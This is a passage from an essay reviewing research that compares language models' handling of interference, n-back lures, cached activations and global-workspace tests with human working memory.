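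The result resembles Sperling's gap between partial and whole report. If the two keys were typical, the model had access to nearly all 46 values but could report almost none when asked for all of them. But the prompt named the keys both before and after the stream, so the model may have paid special attention to those two as it read. Naming them only at the end would make the comparison much more informative.

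Wang and Sun also looked for a word-length effect. People remember fewer long words than short ones, and in 1975 Baddeley and colleagues attributed this to long words taking more time to rehearse. The models showed a similar pattern when each value consisted of several words run together. With 20 updates per key, every model's accuracy fell below 40% when values were ten words long, and most models were close to zero at 40 words.

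Longer answers would be harder to get entirely right even for a system whose memory has no fixed capacity. If a model gets each word right 91% of the time, independently of the others, it will get a ten-word answer entirely right 39% of the time and a 40-word answer 2% of the time. Errors within an answer are probably related, so the actual rates would differ, but they would still fall with length.

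People can reduce interference by deliberately setting old information aside. Telling a model to forget all earlier values of a key improved accuracy by less than ten points at 100 updates, and many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange worked much better. It consisted of a request for the current values, invented answers and a notice that a new set of updates would follow. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. The old values were still in the context, so the model's difficulty must have been at least partly in ignoring them.

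When first asked where the answers were, models correctly responded that they were near the end, but their accuracy barely changed. Reasoning in writing didn't improve accuracy in three of four pairs of related models. These tests all ended in May 2025. Newer models probably do better, since the best now score close to 100% on OpenAI's test with eight similar items, though that is far fewer than 400 old values for each of 46 keys.

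*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared proactive interference with retroactive interference, in which later information disrupts earlier information. Proactive interference had the larger effect in all 39 models tested, the reverse of the usual finding when people learn pairs of words. A model's resistance to one kind was only weakly related to its resistance to the other. Wang and Sun had proposed that models have a single capacity for resisting interference, but they tested only the proactive kind.

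### Letters in the wrong place

In an n-back test, people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. Their performance drops sharply as *n* rises. Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, found the same decline in ChatGPT and concluded that it had a capacity limit strikingly similar to the human one.

*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) gave a simpler explanation. Weak models made errors consistent with comparing letters at the wrong distance, even after detailed instructions and demonstrations. GPT-3.5 often started with the right task but drifted to a different one as its mistakes accumulated. Its low average score may therefore have measured how well it followed the instructions, so these early results are weak evidence of a memory limit.

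*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) repeated the test with better controls on 15 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The prompt contained three solved examples, and the correct answer appeared after every letter so that a model's earlier mistakes couldn't mislead it. The models' answers best fitted the wrong distance in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models and *n* of at least four.

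Performance still fell, from a median d′ of 2.57 at one-back to 0.91 at four-back. Gong's measure, d′, is the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread, where zero is chance. Most errors involved lures, letters that match one at a nearby but wrong position. At two-back, the typical model wrongly reported a match for 79% of lures one place from the correct position, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

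A linear probe on the same models' activations distinguished matches from lures almost perfectly, with a median AUC of 1.00 at two-back. The models' own preference for "match" reached an AUC of only 0.63. The probe typically identified 95% of the lures that a model wrongly accepted. The activations therefore contained the information needed to avoid these errors, but the models' answers reflected little of it.

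On most of the matches that the models missed, the important attention heads were attending to the right letter. In some of these cases, the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer. In others it pointed to the right one, which later layers then lost. To find out what limits performance, Gong intervened on the models:

| Change | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
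| Remove half the letter information from every earlier item except the right one | +0.60 |
| Remove a random part of the activations of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the right letter's identity instead | −1.54 |

Gong concludes that models find the right letter but that other letters interfere when they use it. However, blurring the other letters should help even if attention lands on the wrong one, because the model would then read a blurred letter. The comparison therefore depends on sharpening having failed to help. Sharpening also can't help a head that attends to any earlier copy of the current letter, regardless of its position. This seems to have happened with lures, since attention favoured a neighbouring letter over the right one in 91–96% of the errors on them.

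The second change also makes the task easier for a reason that has little to do with memory. It leaves only the right letter clear, so a model can succeed by checking whether the current letter matches any clear one, without using position. None of the four changes alters the position information that the probe detected. That information seems to have almost no effect on this decision, but showing this would require intervening on it directly.

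### Storage without activity

Some neuroscientists think that people can hold an item in working memory without continuous activity in their neurons. *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* (Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks, 2008) proposed that brief changes in the connections between neurons could store the item until a later signal reactivates it. In 2017, Wolff and colleagues tested this by flashing an irrelevant image while people were remembering a pattern. The pattern then became easier to decode from their brain activity, which had shown little trace of it just before. Alternatively, neurons may have kept the pattern active throughout, but too weakly to measure until the flash.

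The key-value cache works similarly. An entry does nothing until a query matches its key. Gurnee and colleagues note that attention has a known mathematical relationship to this kind of storage in synapses. A researcher who probes only the current token may therefore miss Ruth's allergy, even though attention could retrieve it at the next token. To avoid this, she can also probe earlier positions, or she can add a neutral question and probe again to see whether the question brought the information to the current position, where the model could use it.

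### Testing for a workspace

According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes work in parallel, and a small amount of selected information becomes available to all of them. Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988 as a theory of consciousness, and Dehaene and Naccache later developed it into a theory of the brain. Researchers can test its claims about access to information separately from its claims about consciousness.

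One of those claims is that information enters the workspace abruptly, which the theory calls ignition. A faint image, for example, either becomes reportable or doesn't, with little in between. Dehaene and Naccache asked for a test of this in language models. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two country names and placed the blend in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, they were close to those for one country or the other, even when the blend was as ambiguous as possible.

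This is the predicted pattern, but it isn't specific to the J-space. The rest of the activation also settled on one country, though somewhat later and less sharply. Settling on one country helps a model continue the sentence whether or not it has a workspace.

Another test adapts an experiment on learning across a delay. A model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, every sequence that starts with "violin" ends with "river". Dehaene and Naccache report preliminary results in which removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent. If these results hold up, they would show that a model uses the J-space to connect separate pieces of information even when nobody asks it to report or explain anything.

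Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that people tend to conflate when they use the word "workspace". The weakest, which they accept, is that a model has a set of representations it can report and use flexibly. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, in which current contents affect what enters next and shared mechanisms pass the contents on. The strongest is that the stream also connects specialised modules, as in the original theory. They leave open whether there is such a stream, and the paper itself says that it does not show separate modules.

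How we should measure a model's usable representations depends on whether they share one limited resource. If they do, load from one task should predict failures in another. If not, each kind of content needs its own test. The dual-task results don't fit either view neatly, because two concepts didn't interfere with each other but a concept and a calculation did.

### What carries over

The strongest objection to all these comparisons is that a standard transformer doesn't forget as people do. Human working memory loses information within seconds, so its capacity limits what a person still has. A transformer keeps an exact record of its past activations while they remain in the cache, and in most of the failures above, the model doesn't select or use something that is still there. In Wang and Sun's tests, a longer context window did not help, but a fake exchange that separated old values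 from new ones did, so calling this a "capacity" can misleadingly suggest that models need more room.

A transformer also has no recurrence within a single pass through its layers. People can keep a phone number in mind by silently repeating it, and according to global workspace theory, loops in the brain can sustain a thought for as long as it is needed. A model can only retrieve the information again at each token or write it down. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this is a key difference, but point out that successive layers can imitate some of this processing and that generating text creates its own loop. Even so, a test of how long people can hold an item mostly measures retrieval when it is given to a model.

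These objections apply more to the theories than to the tests. Gong's lures work whether or not a model has anything like human working memory. A benchmark score would have shown only that the models did badly, and a probe would have shown only that they encoded position. The lures produced errors that the encoded position information could have prevented. The experiment in which a model was asked either to name France or to avoid naming it also came from psychology. The same J-space representation mattered for one request and hardly at all for the other. Neither result depends on models having a particular number of memory slots.

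Showing that models have a working memory in the psychological sense would take different evidence. Psychologists treat working memory as a single ability partly because people who do well on one test of it tend to do well on others. Researchers could give the same set of models an n-back test, a test of overwritten values and a dual task, and check whether the scores correlate. They would have to account for model size, since larger models do better at almost everything. For the same reason, the link between size and resistance to interference is weak evidence about working memory in particular. The weak relationship between the two kinds of interference is an early sign that the scores may not correlate. If they don't, researchers will learn little from an n-back score about whether a model can keep track of the latest value in a log, and nothing about whether it will think of Ruth.
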